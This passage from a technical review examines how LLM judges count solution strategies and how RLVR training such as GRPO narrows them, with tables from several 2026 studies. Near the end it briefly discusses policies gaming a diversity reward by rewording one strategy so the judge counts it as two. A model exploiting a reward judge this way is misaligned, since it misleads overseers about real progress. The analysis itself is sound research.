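Reliability also seems to depend on the subject. The annotators agreed on 91% of the intermediate algebra pairs (kappa about 0.8) but on only 67% of those in geometry and in counting and probability (kappa about 0.3), so the human labels are a weak reference for two of the three subjects. All the solutions came from base models, and Lee and colleagues had removed any with faulty reasoning, so the test doesn't measure how well the judge handles flawed solutions or the output of models trained with RLVR.

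Disagreements between judges can change a study's conclusions. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 to compute cov@16 for an untrained 3-billion-parameter model and four versions trained in different ways. The untrained model scored highest with both judges. But among the trained versions, the one that scored highest with GPT-5.2, at 1.88, scored lowest with Claude Sonnet 5, at 1.71. Large differences in strategy counts can hold across judges, but a difference of one or two tenths may depend on which judge is used.

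Other tasks have produced even lower agreement between people. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), two experts sorted 50 reasoning traces by the main heuristic in each, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.37. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge agreed slightly more with each expert (0.45 and 0.48) than the experts did with each other. Jangra and Muresan cite a study of computer programs in which kappa fell from 0.58 to 0.25 when the two programs were more than 500 edits apart. Both people and model judges may find long solutions that differ throughout the hardest to compare.

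Kappa is unstable when a label is rare. Suppose two raters each apply a label to 2 of 50 solutions. If they never pick the same solution, they still agree on 92% of the solutions, but kappa is −0.04. If they pick one solution in common, kappa rises to 0.48. *Learning How to Cube* found kappas near or below zero for heuristics that either rater assigned to at most four traces. This instability matters for strategy diversity because training is most likely to eliminate the rare strategies.

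### Comparing models with a human list

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, listed human strategies for 80 problems from American school contests. They sorted solutions posted on Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics community, into 217 strategy families, an average of 2.7 per problem. Two pairs of coders worked independently on 30 of the problems and agreed on which strategies were present with a kappa of 0.865.

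They then asked four frontier models of the time for one solution to each problem, and separately for several solutions by distinct strategies.

| Model | Accuracy, one solution requested (%) | Valid strategies found | Strategies from the human list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 184 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8 | 152 | 128 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2 | 151 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 110 | 100 |

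Accuracy was near its maximum, while the number of strategies varied widely. Together the four models found 175 of the 217 human strategies, including 36 of 37 in algebra but only 38 of 53 in geometry. They also produced 50 valid strategies that were not in the posted solutions, 36 of them in combinatorics and probability. Those 50 strategies are not necessarily new to mathematics.

The comparison favours people, because the human list pools solutions from many contributors, whereas each model answered once. When Yang and colleagues reran the models on 20 of the problems, DeepSeek's total rose from 28 to 36 of the 55 human strategies after one extra run. Even after three runs, the best model had found only 39. The test also measures what a model can list when asked for different strategies, and a policy that can list four methods might still use the same one in every ordinary rollout.

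GPT-5.4 and a smaller Gemini model did the initial labeling, matching each solution to a strategy family on the list or marking it as new. They agreed with a kappa of 0.805. People resolved the models' disagreements and checked a sample of 261 labels on which the models agreed. The human coder chose the same strategy for only 84.7% of that sample, with a kappa of 0.793. A person may therefore disagree with a label that both models chose, and about one in seven of the shared labels might change if people reviewed them all. The two labeling models also come from the same families as two of the models under test, which could bias the comparison.

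Yang and colleagues report higher kappas than those implied by Lee and colleagues' figures, but the tasks differ. Matching a solution to a written description is probably easier than deciding from scratch whether two solutions differ.

### How finely should a judge divide solutions?

Even a perfectly consistent judge needs a rule for how large a difference must be to count. Suppose a model writes eight correct solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Three use the quadratic formula and two complete the square. Two factor by looking for numbers with sum 5 and product 6, and one factors by splitting −5x into −2x − 3x. A judge could reasonably group them in any of these ways:

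| Grouping | Group sizes | Effective number of strategies | cov@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight together, as algebra rather than graphing | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Formula or completing the square; factoring | 5, 3 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
| Each of the four methods separately | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3.75 | 3.00 |

The effective number of strategies nearly quadruples between the first row and the last, though the solutions are the same. Two studies can therefore report very different diversity for similar models just because their judges differ on how dissimilar two solutions must be to count as separate strategies. This seems to be a common reason for judges to disagree, and it was the main one among the judges of program pairs described earlier.

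Using the same judge for both models doesn't fully solve the problem, because which model looks more diverse can still depend on how finely the judge groups solutions. Suppose model A uses the quadratic formula four times and factors four times, applying each method the same way every time. Model B always factors, but in four equally common ways. A coarse grouping gives A two strategies and B one, while a fine grouping gives A two and B four.

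Published prompts differ in how they tell the judge to group solutions. *Poly-EPO* (2026) uses a particularly fine grouping, based on both the overall framework and the techniques at key intermediate steps. The table compares it with the others.

| Study | What the judge compares | What makes a strategy different |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | All eight rollouts | A completely distinct overall strategy; sub-steps don't count |
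| Lee and colleagues | Chunks of up to eight solutions | A substantial difference in tools, structure or viewpoint; merge if unsure |
| *Poly-EPO* | All sampled responses | The overall framework and the techniques at key steps |
| Duan and Thomson, during training | Two solutions | At least one step of a different kind |
| Duan and Thomson, in evaluation | Solutions from both models together | A different one-sentence summary of the method |
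| Yang and colleagues | One solution and a human list | A different decisive step |

Duan and Thomson use different rules in training and evaluation to decide whether two solutions use the same method. Their training judge scores each pair from 0 (certainly different methods) to 100 (certainly the same), with 50 for unsure. They accept any score below 95, so a second solution can count as different even when its score indicates that the methods are probably the same. In evaluation, their judge must treat changes of substitution or case division as variants of one method. This difference may help explain why training on accepted alternatives added so few strategies to the final count.

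Definitions of a strategy can differ widely, even for solving a quadratic equation. Hu and colleagues treat factoring and the quadratic formula as a standard example of two strategies. When Lee and colleagues select problems for their test set, they tell the judge to assign only one strategy to any problem that reduces directly to a standard equation, such as a quadratic. Under that rule, factoring and the quadratic formula would count as one strategy.

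Even with a human-written list of strategies, someone has to decide which solutions count as the same strategy. One problem in *Beyond Accuracy* is to count the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. The list gives two strategies, one that matches each tower to an arrangement of all nine cubes and another that adds up three cases according to the colour of the cube left out. GPT-5.4 started from all 3⁸ colourings and subtracted those with too many cubes of some colour. Yang and colleagues count this as the case-based strategy because they treat complementary counting as equivalent to it in their notes, but another mathematician might well call it a third strategy.

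If each fine group lies inside one coarse group, researchers can report both levels. In the example of eight solutions, the fine count (3.75) is the coarse count (1.94) multiplied by the effective number of variants within a coarse strategy (1.93). Reporting both factors separates shifts in the balance between main ideas from changes in how the solutions carry them out.

### Other sources of error

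Judges can separate solutions for superficial reasons. In early trials, Lee and colleagues found that a judge given a simple prompt often separated solutions that differed only in notation, formatting or a final check. They added a list of differences to ignore and a last step in which the judge looks for groups to merge. These instructions reduce false splits but can also make the judge miss real differences.

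A false split can inflate cov@16 more than it inflates the effective number of strategies. If 16 solutions share a strategy and the judge wrongly separates one, cov@16 rises from 1 to 2, while the effective number of strategies rises only from 1 to 1.26. Errors can be larger when the judge works in chunks, because each representative stands for several solutions. If 64 solutions share a strategy and the judge fails to merge one representative that stands for eight of them, cov@16 rises from 1 to 1.91.

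The order and length of the solutions can also affect a language model's labels. A judge might use the first solution as the standard for comparing the rest, or label a long solution as different because it contains extra checks. If the solutions are split into chunks, their order also affects which ones the judge compares directly. A long solution may try one method, abandon it and finish with another. Duan and Thomson instruct their judge to label such a solution by the method that produced the answer.

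Problems with only one sensible method make a loss of strategies look smaller in the average. If training reduces the number of strategies from three to two on a third of the problems, and the rest allow only one, the average falls from 1.67 to 1.33. Lee and colleagues avoid this by keeping only problems with at least three workable strategies, which were about 33% of MATH training problems and 49% of OlympiadBench problems. On 50 problems with human labels, the judge's decisions about whether strategies differed had a precision of 96% and a recall of 87%, so it missed real differences more often than it reported false ones. The selection still depends on what GPT-5.2 classifies as a strategy, and strategy counts on these problems don't represent mathematics problems in general.

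Finally, a right answer can come from invalid reasoning. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a model had to find the area where two triangles overlap. Its solution computes the area of one triangle as zero, reasons in a circle and produces several contradictory values, including the correct one. The coders matched it to a known strategy but marked it as invalid. If a study included such solutions, a confused argument could be counted as a rare strategy. The audit by Fu and colleagues described earlier found that about 7% of accepted solutions were unsound.

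Whether a solution is valid isn't always clear, though. In the angle-bisector problem, two of the six correct solutions place the right angle at A instead of B. Nothing later depends on the mistake, so only a strict check would reject them. The two language-model coders in *Beyond Accuracy* agreed about validity 93.9% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.651, because most solutions were valid and the coders would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance.

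Studies differ in how they handle responses with flawed reasoning. Duan and Thomson use a separate prompt during training to check for misapplied formulas, arithmetic slips and conclusions that don't follow. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* computes a second diversity score from only those responses whose reasoning passes a faithfulness check. *Poly-EPO* groups wrong solutions with right ones if they differ only by an arithmetic error, and puts spurious outputs in a separate group. This grouping is suitable for studying which strategies a policy attempts, but not for counting the strategies that work.

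### A protocol for counting strategies

A careful study could limit most of these errors as follows:

1. Define a strategy before looking at the results, with examples on both sides of the line, and report counts at a coarser and a finer level.
2. Choose problems that allow several workable strategies. Add some that allow only one, where any second group is probably a judge's error.
3. Sample the same number of solutions from each model, remove those with wrong answers or invalid reasoning, and compare equal numbers of the rest.
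4. Hide which model wrote each solution, mix the models' solutions together, and have the judge sort them into one shared set of groups.
5. Add reworded copies of some solutions, which the judge should keep with the originals, and pairs that people agree are different.
6. Repeat the grouping in several random orders and with a judge from another model family. If training used a judge as a reward, use a different one for evaluation.
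7. Have at least two people label a random sample of pairs without seeing the judge's labels, including pairs from the trained models. About 300 independent pairs would estimate an agreement rate near 85% to within four percentage points. Report raw agreement and kappa for each subject.
8. Report cov@N and the effective number of strategies with confidence intervals over problems, and treat a difference as real only if it survives the change of judge.

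## What happens to strategy diversity during training?

Three studies counted strategies before and after GRPO, and each found fewer afterwards. The losses ranged from 6% to half.

| Study | Model | Measure | Training rollouts | Before | After GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Not All Entropy Is Equal* | 3B | Effective number, relative to the start | 64,000 | 100% | 94.2% | −6% |
| *Not All Entropy Is Equal* | 7B | Effective number, relative to the start | 64,000 | 100% | 89.6% | −10% |
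| Lee and colleagues | 3B | cov@16 | 102,000 | 2.30 | 1.79 | −22% |
| Lee and colleagues | 7B | cov@16 | 102,000 | 1.96 | 1.76 | −10% |
| *DyJR* | 4B | Strategies in 16 solutions, right or wrong | 983,000 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −50% |

*DyJR*, which found the largest loss of diversity, also trained by far the most. It used nearly ten times as many rollouts as Lee and colleagues and a learning rate 20 times as high. *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, which found the smallest loss, updated only a small set of added weights (LoRA). The studies differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but Lee and colleagues also varied the length of training directly. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model for 200 steps instead of 100, cov@16 fell further, from 1.79 to 1.45. Single-attempt accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 27.8% to 31.4%, while pass@32 fell slightly, from 64.4% to 63.7%.

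The measures aren't interchangeable either. If a problem has two strategies and the rarer one's share falls from a third to a tenth, the effective number of strategies falls by 27% but cov@16 by only 9%, because 16 solutions usually include the rarer one. Cov@16 starts to fall quickly once a strategy becomes very rare.

*DyJR*'s count includes wrong solutions, so part of its drop may come from the model abandoning methods that never worked. The drop is still large. The judge found two or more strategies on 78% of the 50 problems before training and on 12% after GRPO. With replay of recent correct solutions, the figure was 58%. On a problem asking for the number of digits in 8⁵ · 5¹⁰ · 15⁵, the base model sometimes paired the factors of 2 and 5 to get 243 · 10¹⁵ and sometimes took the logarithm of the product, both of which work.

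### Six training objectives

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* provides the widest comparison of training objectives. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on the same 8,000 problems with GRPO and five alternatives. Three of the alternatives, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, appeared in the discussion of clipping. The other two are EP-GRPO, which adjusts the advantage according to token entropy and adds a signal from comparing the policy with a reference model, and GTPO, which limits the growth in entropy that comes from penalising confident solutions.

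The researchers measured retention by sampling solutions to the same 200 problems before training and at four points during it. A model sorted the correct and valid solutions by strategy, and people audited its grouping. Each pair of figures in the table gives the 3-billion-parameter model first and the 7-billion-parameter model second. The paper plots all the entropy curves but describes only three in words, mainly for the smaller model.

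| Objective | Token entropy | MATH500 accuracy (%) | pass@64 (%) | Strategy retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.6 / 36.0 | 92.8 / 94.8 | 100 / 100 |
| GRPO | – | 63.8 / 71.8 | 93.0 / 93.0 | 94.2 / 89.6 |
| DAPO | – | 64.4 / 77.2 | 91.2 / 92.6 | 91.1 / 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | Among the lowest at the end | 65.4 / 72.8 | 93.2 / – | 96.0 / 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | Higher late in training | 62.6 / 68.6 | 93.6 / 94.0 | 94.8 / 92.3 |
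| EP-GRPO | – | 61.4 / 73.2 | 93.2 / 94.8 | 99.9 / 96.2 |
| GTPO | Near zero a quarter of the way through | 61.0 / 71.0 | 85.6 / 89.6 | 83.7 / 85.9 |

The larger Clip-Cov model's figures come from a checkpoint just before its training run failed. (The paper elsewhere gives that checkpoint's MATH500 accuracy as 60.8%.)

Token entropy was a poor predictor of how much strategy diversity each method retained. At the smaller model size, Clip-Cov finished with some of the lowest entropy but kept slightly more of its strategy diversity than KL-Cov, which preserved more entropy. GTPO best fits the usual worry about entropy collapse, since it had almost no entropy and retained the least diversity at both sizes.

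Even GTPO's retention was about 85%, although its policy had very little randomness. This is possible because a choice among a few strategies adds almost nothing to token entropy. Retention may also have been high because there was little diversity to lose. A policy with a single strategy has an effective number of 1, so retention can't fall below 1/N₀, where N₀ is the effective number before training. If N₀ were 1.2, complete collapse would still give a retention of 83%, so retention alone doesn't show how close GTPO came to collapse.

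DAPO includes clip-higher, which is supposed to preserve diversity, yet it kept slightly less diversity than plain GRPO at both sizes. The gaps of 3.1 and 0.8 points, from one training run each, are too small to show that DAPO does harm, and DAPO also changes which problems the model trains on. *DyJR* shows that clip-higher doesn't prevent a large loss of diversity. Its GRPO runs used the raised clipping limit of 1.28, and the number of strategies still halved. Clip-higher might slow the loss, as the argument about rare tokens suggests, but neither study compares strategy counts with and without the raised limit while holding everything else fixed.

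All 12 trained models had retention below 100%, but this is weaker evidence than 12 independent results because the six figures at each model size are divided by the same estimate for the untrained model. If that estimate is too high by chance, all six figures will be too low. EP-GRPO's 99.9% at the smaller size is effectively no loss.

### Failed solutions and pass@64

Some of the mismatch between entropy and retention comes from wrong answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared 12 models and found that failed solutions had higher token entropy than successful ones in all of them. Harder problems could explain this, since they account for most of the failures and may make a model less certain whether or not it succeeds. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on problems where a model had at least eight failed and eight successful solutions, which left 40 to 57 problems per model.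 Failed solutions still had higher entropy in all 12 models, and the confidence interval ruled out equal entropy in ten. The two exceptions were the GTPO models, which had little entropy left to compare.

Models that retained more strategies tended to have higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 across the six smaller models and 1.00 across the five larger ones with a pass@64 score. Two unrelated rankings of five models would match perfectly one time in 120, so the 1.00 is less impressive than it looks. Excluding GTPO lowers the correlation among the smaller models to 0.67. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model doesn't fit the pattern, because it had the most strategies but a lower pass@64 than four of the six trained versions.

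Lee and colleagues' results show a weaker relationship. Across their four trained models, the rank correlation between cov@16 and pass@32 is 0.2 for the smaller size and 0.4 for the larger. GRPO raised pass@32 at both sizes while lowering coverage, presumably because the gain in accuracy outweighed the effect of losing strategies. Lee and colleagues measured pass@32 on OlympiadBench and coverage on MATH problems, which may also weaken the link.

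### Rewarding variety in text, equations and embeddings

If ordinary training narrows a model, an obvious response is to pay it for varied solutions. Lee and colleagues tested two methods of this kind. The first, DQO, adds a reward based on the embeddings of all the rollouts for a problem:

D = log det(M + εI)

M is the matrix of similarities between the embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. For two rollouts with similarity s, the determinant is about 1 − s². If the similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the determinant rises from 0.19 to 0.36, whether the model found a new strategy or reworded an old one.

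The second method is DIVER, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. It gives each correct rollout a bonus for differing from the others in its group. In the text version, DIVER-TD, the bonus is the average of 1 − BLEU over the other rollouts. In the equation version, DIVER-ED, it is the share of the rollout's equations that appear in no other rollout.

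Lee and colleagues trained each model for 100 steps on MATH. To measure coverage, they started with 150 problems that allow several strategies and kept those that every version of the smaller model solved often enough to compute cov@16. They measured accuracy on OlympiadBench. The three-seed column gives the mean and standard deviation.

| Training | 3B pass@1 (%) | 3B pass@32 (%) | 3B cov@16 | 3B cov@16, three seeds | 7B pass@1 (%) | 7B pass@32 (%) | 7B cov@16 |
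|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.30 | – | 19.1 | 66.5 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.79 | 1.71 ± 0.09 | 37.1 | 71.7 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 26.5 | 63.9 | 1.85 | 1.69 ± 0.14 | 31.9 | 66.2 | 1.51 |
| DIVER-TD | 28.2 | 65.9 | 1.52 | 1.61 ± 0.09 | 38.4 | 72.2 | 1.52 |
| DIVER-ED | 29.3 | 66.7 | 1.88 | 1.75 ± 0.12 | 39.4 | 71.1 | 1.57 |

None of the methods restored the base model's coverage. Over three seeds, every trained version of the smaller model had average coverage more than four standard deviations below the untrained model's, and the differences between methods were within seed-to-seed variation. For the larger model, all three methods that reward variety ended with lower coverage than plain GRPO, although each method was run only once.

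Coverage can't fall below 1, so the percentage changes understate the loss of diversity. Before training, the smaller model averaged 1.30 strategies beyond the first, and after GRPO it averaged 0.79, a fall of 40%. The estimate depends on the judge. The decline in cov@16 under GRPO was 0.52 with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 0.34 with Claude Sonnet 5.

DQO seemed to keep more strategies over a longer run. After 200 steps, its coverage was 1.59, compared with 1.45 for both GRPO and DIVER-TD. But its single-attempt accuracy was 25.9%, slightly lower than after 100 steps, so it may have kept more strategies partly because it learned less.

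### Where the gain in text variety came from

DIVER did preserve the variety it rewarded. To see why strategies declined anyway, Lee and colleagues split text variety into pairs of solutions that share a strategy and pairs that don't:

TD = α·d_same + (1 − α)·d_diff

Here α is the share of pairs with the same strategy, and d_same and d_diff are the average text distances within the two kinds of pair. With bars for averages over two checkpoints, the change between them is

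ΔTD = ᾱ·Δd_same + (1 − ᾱ)·Δd_diff + Δα·(d̄_same − d̄_diff)

Suppose the share of same-strategy pairs rises from 70% to 80%, while d_same rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and d_diff stays at 0.7. The first term adds 0.075, the second adds nothing, and the third subtracts 0.015. Text variety rises by 0.06 even though the solutions use fewer strategies or use them less evenly.

Between steps 25 and 100 of training with DIVER, text variety rose, and 80.6% of the gain came from the first term, variation within strategies. A policy with fewer than two strategies per 16 solutions will usually have a high α, the share of solution pairs that use the same strategy. If α is about 0.8, a uniform increase in distance across all pairs would put 80% of the gain within strategies. So most of the variation DIVER rewarded was within a strategy, but the 80.6% doesn't show that DIVER favoured rewording over new strategies.

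The equation version gives cleaner evidence, because Lee and colleagues compared sets of solutions with a fixed mix of strategies. The share of distinct equations rose sharply in sets of four solutions that all used one strategy, but stayed fairly steady in sets with two solutions from each of two strategies. The model seems to have learned to write different equations for the same strategy.

Text measures can also reverse the ranking of training methods by how many strategies they retain. Hu and colleagues tracked text and equation variety during training and found that both held up under clip-higher but declined under a covariance-based method. In the comparison of six objectives, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov retained more strategies than DAPO, which uses clip-higher. The two experiments used different models and data, so the reversal is only suggestive. In the DIVER paper, a language-model judge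 ranked DIVER's solutions best in 76.4% of cases, which Hu and colleagues took as a sign that the variety was not just superficial. But the judge rated qualities such as completeness and logic, and excellent solutions can all use the same strategy.

### Known strategies in database queries

Judges can mislabel strategies, so *DyJR* also includes an experiment where a program can identify each strategy from its opening phrase alone, such as "Query Plan". Before RLVR, the researchers taught a model five ways to turn questions into database queries: splitting the question into parts, planning the query first, working step by step, imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and imitating GPT-4o's solutions.

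They then sampled 32 responses to each test question. Before RLVR, all five types appeared on about 80% of questions. After GRPO, the responses to 95% of questions were all of one type. With replay, 89% of questions still had at least two types, though the paper reports at most four.

Only a policy that strongly favors one type would give GRPO's result. If one type had the same share q on every question, then q³² = 0.95 and q is about 99.8%. A group of eight rollouts would then include any other type only about 1% of the time, so further training would have almost no examples from which to relearn the others.

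The opening phrase is an imperfect label for strategy. A response can start with "Query Plan" and then do no planning, and the difference between imitating GPT-4o and imitating DeepSeek-R1 may be more one of style than of strategy. The count also doesn't measure whether responses are correct. But it shows that GRPO can nearly eliminate alternatives that a model had been producing regularly, and a change in how a judge grouped solutions can't explain this result.

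In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for how working solutions disappear. They consider an idealised policy that maximises reward minus β times its divergence from the base model. The result is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Training only rewards the correct solutions it samples, so it treats a correct solution it never samples like a wrong one. If we treat each strategy as a single solution, one with a probability of 30% appears in 94% of groups of eight samples, and one with a probability of 2% appears in 15%. If every correct solution had r = 1 whether or not it was sampled, training would multiply all their probabilities by the same factor. Two strategies that started with two-thirds and one-third of the correct solutions would then keep those shares.

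On this account, much of the loss of diversity comes from limited sampling rather than from the reward. The formula doesn't describe the runs in *DyJR* exactly, because GRPO's updates are more complicated and *DyJR* omits the penalty for moving away from a reference model. But the explanation fits the success of replay, which keeps rare correct solutions in use for longer.

### Losses before reinforcement learning

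The mathematics experiments above start from base models, but developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before RLVR. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, through three training sequences. The Think and Instruct versions went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in the average embedding distance between answers over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

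| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Reinforcement learning caused only a small part of the total loss of diversity, and in the Think model it slightly increased diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model's outputs were already so uniform that reinforcement learning could only broaden them. The model's fine-tuning data came from just two other models, which would help explain the early drop.

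This increase is not evidence that reinforcement learning added strategies. The tasks include summaries and stories as well as mathematics, and most of the increase came from code and summarisation. Karouzos and colleagues also removed the reasoning before the final answer, where a Think model would try different methods. Averages can also hide large losses. On the GSM8K school mathematics benchmark, the reinforcement learning stage reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

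RL-Zero's variants had single-attempt accuracies of about 50% to 61% on GSM8K, against 56% for the base model. Since accuracy improved so little, RL-Zero's 93% may only mean that the model kept its diversity on this task because training hardly changed it.

Some of the narrowing came from models making fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers on mathematics, 57–64% of the fall in embedding distance remained. Among correct answers, the base model had a Vendi score of 1.7, while the final Think and Instruct versions scored 1.3 to 1.6 on most of the tasks with checkable answers. The gap would probably be larger with equal numbers of correct answers, because the base model gave fewer and the Vendi score tends to rise with the number of solutions.

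If fine-tuning has already removed most alternatives, RLVR has fewer left to remove. The percentage losses measured in base models may therefore not apply to models that had other training first.

### Entropy bonuses remain untested

None of the studies discussed so far counted judged strategies in a model trained with an entropy bonus. Gai and colleagues came closest when they added an entropy bonus to GRPO on four tasks and compared its effect on pass@8 with the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem. They estimated that average from 200 problems per task.

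| Task | Distinct correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The entropy bonus helped only on tasks whose problems had many solutions. Gai and colleagues conclude that it increases diversity but reduces accuracy, which is worthwhile when there are many correct solutions. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only four tasks, which differ in much more than the number of solutions. Huang and colleagues' experiments showed that even within one task, Countdown, an entropy bonus can help or badly harm a model, depending on the bonus's strength and the permitted length.

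Distinct solutions can use the same strategy. In Countdown, for example, two expressions can reach the target by the same idea with different numbers. Pass@8 doesn't measure the number of distinct solutions or strategies. Countdown would still be a convenient place to start measuring strategy diversity, because a program could list the correct expressions that a model writes with and without the bonus, and a judge would then have only the easier job of grouping short formulas.

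## Do strategy measures survive being used as rewards?

Lee and colleagues tested a judge that matched people's labels on 85% of pairs of solutions, but the models that wrote those solutions had never been trained with the judge as a reward. Training is a harder test, because a policy can earn a diversity reward either by using more strategies or by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

Suppose a policy's usual strategy succeeds 90% of the time and a real alternative succeeds 60% of the time, but the judge mistakes one way of writing the usual strategy for a different strategy. If each correct solution earns 1 plus a bonus b for being unusual, the real alternative earns 0.6(1 + b) on average and the reworded usual strategy earns 0.9(1 + b), which is 50% more however large the bonus is. Entropy bonuses have much the same weakness, since a policy loses the least reward by varying its output where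 the variation doesn't affect the answer. The results of the two main experiments on whether policies learn this kind of rewording in practice seem to conflict.

### Dividing the advantage by cluster size

Hu and colleagues report a success. In their method, Uniqueness-Aware Reinforcement Learning, a judge sorts all eight rollouts for a problem into clusters by strategy, and the method replaces each rollout's advantage A with

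A′ = A / f^α

where f is the number of rollouts in the same cluster and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0 this is ordinary GRPO.

In the earlier group of eight solutions to the quadratic, two were correct using the formula, one was correct using factoring and five were incorrect. If four of the incorrect solutions also used the formula and the fifth tried to complete the square, the clusters have six, one and one members.

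| Rollouts | Cluster size | GRPO | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, formula | 6 | +1.29 | +0.53 | +0.22 |
| One correct, factoring | 1 | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Four incorrect, formula | 6 | −0.77 | −0.32 | −0.13 |
| One incorrect, completing the square | 1 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

With α = 1, the method reinforces the factoring rollout six times as strongly as each correct rollout that uses the quadratic formula, as intended. But it also penalises the failed attempt to complete the square six times as heavily as each failed attempt with the quadratic formula. Hu and colleagues note that incorrect rollouts remain penalised whatever their weight, but the weighting also makes the penalty largest when the strategy is rare. A policy that has just begun to try a new strategy will probably fail at it often, so this could discourage the exploration that the method is meant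 to encourage. Applying the weight only to correct rollouts would avoid the problem.

The net effect on a strategy is easy to work out for α = 1. Adding up A/f over a cluster gives the average advantage of its members, which is

(q − p)/σ

where q is the cluster's success rate, p is the whole group's success rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO's total is the same quantity multiplied by the cluster's size. The method therefore stops a strategy from gaining just because it is common, which is the self-reinforcing cycle described at the start. But a rare strategy that succeeds less often than the group average still loses ground. And if all eight rollouts are correct, every advantage is zero and dividing it changes nothing, so the method can't restore a lost strategy on problems the policy always solves.

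### Gains in pass@k and a small human audit

Hu and colleagues summarise pass@k with AUC@K, the average height of the pass@k curve between k = 1 and k = K. The table gives their results (%) for a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, trained separately for mathematics, physics and medicine. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions.

| Benchmark | AUC@64: before RLVR | AUC@64: GRPO | AUC@64: Uniqueness-Aware | AUC@256: before RLVR | AUC@256: GRPO | AUC@256: Uniqueness-Aware |
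|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 16.0 | 30.2 | 27.3 | 33.5 |
| HLE, mathematics | 11.2 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 29.1 | 27.3 | 29.1 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 21.2 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 32.2 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Medical cases | 55.5 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 69.0 |

The method beat GRPO throughout, by several points on AIME and by less than one point in medicine. It also beat two token-level methods, DAPO and updating only on high-entropy tokens. With an 8-billion-parameter model, its AUC@64 on HLE was 21.7%, compared with 20.1% for DAPO and 20.5% for high-entropy updating. On physics, the scores were 36.5%, 36.1% and 35.4%, in the same order. These gaps are small enough that running a few training seeds for each method would be useful.

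Token entropy fell steadily under GRPO in all three model families. With the new method it stayed higher and more stable, and rose in some runs, although the method doesn't reward it. So rewarding rare strategies can also keep token entropy up, but the rise alone doesn't confirm that the policy found more strategies.

These gains in pass@k might also come from a shift in training towards problems for which the judge finds more strategies. With α = 1, the method divides all the advantages for a problem by eight if its eight rollouts share a strategy, and leaves them unchanged if the judge finds eight strategies. The optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels a uniform change in the size of the updates, but not a change in the balance between problems. Researchers could test this explanation by shuffling the cluster sizes among the rollouts for each problem, which would keep the problem's set of weights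 the same but break their connection to rare strategies.

The human audit of 20 AIME problems described earlier gives more direct evidence about strategies. It measured cover@32, the share of listed methods found in 32 samples. The trained model matched the original instruction-tuned model on 16 problems and covered more methods on the other four. On one geometry problem, the original model found two of five human methods and the trained model found all five. On a combinatorics problem, the original model found one of four methods and the trained model found three.

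Every difference favored the model rewarded for rare strategies, which is encouraging, but only four problems showed any difference. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would favor the same model one time in eight. Cover@32 also rises with accuracy, because a rare method is more likely to appear when there are more correct solutions. A method used in 5% of a model's correct solutions has a 19% chance of appearing among four correct solutions and a 56% chance among 16. The main limitation is that the audit had no model trained with plain GRPO, so it doesn't show whether the extra methods came from rewarding rare strategies or from the higher accuracy that any RLVR might have brought.

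### Training on a judge's clusters

Lee and colleagues made the comparison with GRPO, using judges to count strategies. They kept the 3-billion-parameter base model and training setup from the previous section, but had an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, sort the correct rollouts for each problem. They then added a bonus to the reward of each correct rollout, based on the size n of its cluster. They tried three formulas:

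- **Square root:** 1/√n
- **Smoothed square root:** √(3/(n + 2)), which makes less of small differences in cluster size
- **Linear:** 1/n

The square-root formula gives the highest total reward when correct rollouts are spread evenly over the strategies. Eight correct rollouts in one cluster receive a total reward of 8/√8 = 2.83, while two clusters of four receive 4.00. The total rises by the same amount whether the policy has found a second strategy or has led the judge to split one strategy into two clusters.

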